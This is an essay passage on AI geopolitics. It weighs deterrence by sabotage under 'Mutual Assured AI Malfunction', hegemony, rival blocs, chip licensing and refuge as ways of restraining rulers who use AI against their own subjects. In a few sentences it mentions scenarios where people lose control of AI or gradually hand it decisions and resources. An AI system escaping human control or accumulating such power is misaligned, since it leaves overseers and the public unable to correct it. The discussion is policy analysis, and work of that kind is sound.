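Rivals might instead try to stop anyone from getting so far ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this may be the default if governments agree on nothing better.

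David Abecassis sets out the main objections in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The suggested trigger for sabotage is AI research that runs without people, but automation increases gradually and foreigners would have trouble seeing when it was complete. Inspections would help, but states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, and they can't make a convincing threat until they know what the other side is doing. Sabotage may also slow a project without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage between the United States and China never halted AI development.

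Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury and that their supply chains are fragile. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also think vague threats can work, noting that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. They aim to gain some years to build a more stable system.

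This reply is fairly convincing about a rival that needs imported chips and enormous buildings, but less so about a self-sufficient power that could scatter and replace its computers. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early, because once the lead is large enough the strongest systems already exist. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reviewed the dispute in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and found it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over a nuclear rival's seemingly harmless research, but think one of them might risk nuclear war to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage.

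All of this concerns the safety of states rather than their subjects. A government that fears conquest has no reason to sabotage its rival's surveillance cameras or police drones, which can run on ordinary chips. Sabotage could still help a ruler's subjects indirectly, by preserving other strong countries that might publicise killings or take in refugees.

### If one power dominates

Nobody outside could penalise a hegemon that had also overcome other countries' nuclear weapons. If those weapons still deterred it, their owners could protect themselves but not the hegemon's subjects. Disapproving governments would have reason to keep quiet, because they might want the hegemon's medicines and machines.

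The hegemon's rulers might also have less to gain from killing. In the worked example, the rulers who lived on rents had to share almost half of all output because their subjects might win a war. Subjects facing an army of machines would have almost no chance of winning, so the rulers could support them on 1 percent of output and would gain only 15 by killing them, instead of 725. A little kindness or fear of disgrace might be enough to prevent the killing. But almost nothing would stop a ruler who hated a minority, and an indifferent ruler might let people starve to keep the 1 percent.

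### If two blocs face each other

Two self-sufficient blocs could hurt each other through war or sabotage, but each would threaten to do so only to protect itself. They might even agree to ignore how each treated its own people.

Rivalry between states has sometimes helped people whom neither side cared much about. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to reject school segregation, partly because racial discrimination gave the Soviet Union material for propaganda. Washington cared about Soviet criticism because it wanted allies in Asia and Africa. Self-sufficient blocs would want fewer allies, though they might still compete for prestige.

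Competition could also make both sides treat their subjects worse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and economies have served people partly because they needed them. If AI could do people's work better than they could, rivalry would push governments to give it resources and decisions even if no ruler wished anyone harm. A bloc that spent 5 percent of its output supporting people might fear losing ground to one that spent nothing.

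Foreign threats would do little to stop such a drift, because no ruler could reverse it alone without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues raise the more extreme possibility that people lose control of AI altogether, which might leave no human ruler to deter.

### If a bloc's members still need one another

Foreign pressure would be most likely to work within a bloc of democracies that still relied on each other's industries. If the leading member began killing its own people, voters in the other countries might demand that their governments cut off supplies. But those governments might also depend on the leader for military protection.

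Rules agreed beforehand would help only if a guilty member could not block their enforcement. The European Union can suspend a government's voting rights for serious abuses, but only after every other member agrees that the abuses have taken place. In the late 2010s Hungary and Poland each promised to block such a finding against the other, and neither lost its vote.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a democratic bloc in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Its members would use their control of chips to gain a military lead, then share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Hendrycks and Khoja quote his later remark that a temporary lead could become durable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei acknowledged that democracies could also turn AI on their own people, and called for firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

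This plan would leave fewer autocracies able to kill with impunity, but nobody outside the leading democracy could correct it if it stopped being democratic. Spreading essential industries across several members would preserve some check, but it would also slow the bloc down and give each government a reason to build the industries it lacked.

### If power stays dispersed

Many analysts doubt that any country will pull so far ahead. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, with no single finish line. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) argues that countries that cope well with accidents and misuse could gain more than the fastest countries. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) calls for the United States to become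 resilient enough to avoid disaster however the race goes. The spread of open-weight models in 2026 supports these doubts so far.

Dispersed power would preserve today's foreign constraints, along with their failures. It could also leave some people worse off, because many more rulers could buy machines to replace their soldiers and workers.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI's effect on governments to that of oil. To keep rulers dependent on their people, they recommend AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, wide ownership of that AI, and stronger democratic institutions. If this worked, foreign restraints would matter less. But once a person adds nothing to what a machine can do alone, employers and armies will save money by leaving the person out.

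### Binding a leader in advance

A country that is likely to lead may accept limits while it is still unsure that it will. Suppose an unrestrained leader would get 100 and its rival 0, while under an agreement the leader would get 80 and the rival 40. A country with an even chance of leading would get 50 on average without the agreement and 60 with it, so it should sign. If it thinks its chance is 80 percent, it can expect 80 without the agreement and 72 with it, so it should refuse. In this invented case, agreement is possible only while neither side is more than two-thirds sure that it will lead.

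*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a model of two states to find how harmful racing must be before a pause on superintelligence is in their own interest. Pimpale thinks a country already ahead has no incentive to sign a treaty that would help only its rival. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration is determined to win, while China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. There may still be time to negotiate, but only if Washington comes to doubt it will win or to fear the race itself.

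The agreement would also have to hold after one side had won. Shared control of computing power might make that possible. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests giving access to advanced chips only to countries that meet agreed safety standards, and perhaps switching off the chips of those that break the rules. Several governments could jointly license the chips, which would stop working unless most of those governments renewed the licence each month. A cutoff would then take effect in weeks, rather than years as it does now.

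Few governments would let foreigners switch off their hospitals and banks, and a ruler might find a way to disable the lock. The strongest powers would probably impose such controls on others before accepting them themselves. Davidson's Forethought essay suggests that AI might one day let countries make promises they can't break, but nobody has shown how this would work between states.

Brundage's conditions concern dangerous AI, but negotiators could add others on how governments treat their subjects, such as access for inspectors to prisons or a ban on police machines that kill without a human order. The people most at risk would not take part in the talks, so some government would have to use its bargaining power on their behalf. The right to leave the country may be the easiest demand to win, as it was with the Soviet Union.

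People who leave also need a country that will admit them. In July 1938, 32 governments met at Évian in France to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, which still wanted Jews to leave, and almost none agreed to admit more. AI might make refuge more affordable. Supporting 10 million refugees at $15,000 each would cost $150 billion a year, or 0.25 percent of the output of a $60 trillion bloc, and the share would shrink as the bloc's economy grew. But if machines did most of the work, host countries would have less economic reason to want newcomers. Refuge would be most useful in a world of two blocs, because under a single hegemon there might be nowhere safe to go.

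### Whether such a power would stop killing elsewhere

A self-sufficient power could also rescue people whom nobody can protect today. It would not need a murderous ruler's oil, bases or votes, so it would have less reason to shield him. It could also send machines instead of soldiers. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia, and fear of more such losses helped keep the United States out of Rwanda the next spring. If the power could disarm nuclear states, even their rulers would have to take its threats seriously. But by Pimpale's estimate, a first strike would kill tens of thousands of people, so it would save lives only if it prevented more deaths than that. Other countries would also suspect that the rescue was an excuse for conquest.

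Being able to protect foreigners easily would not make a government want to do it. The best precedent for such protection may be Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which it pursued for some sixty years while it had the world's strongest navy. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. They explained it mainly by the influence of religious reformers, whose votes British governments needed. A government that no longer depended on its own people would not face such pressure, so whether it protected foreigners would depend on what its rulers wanted.
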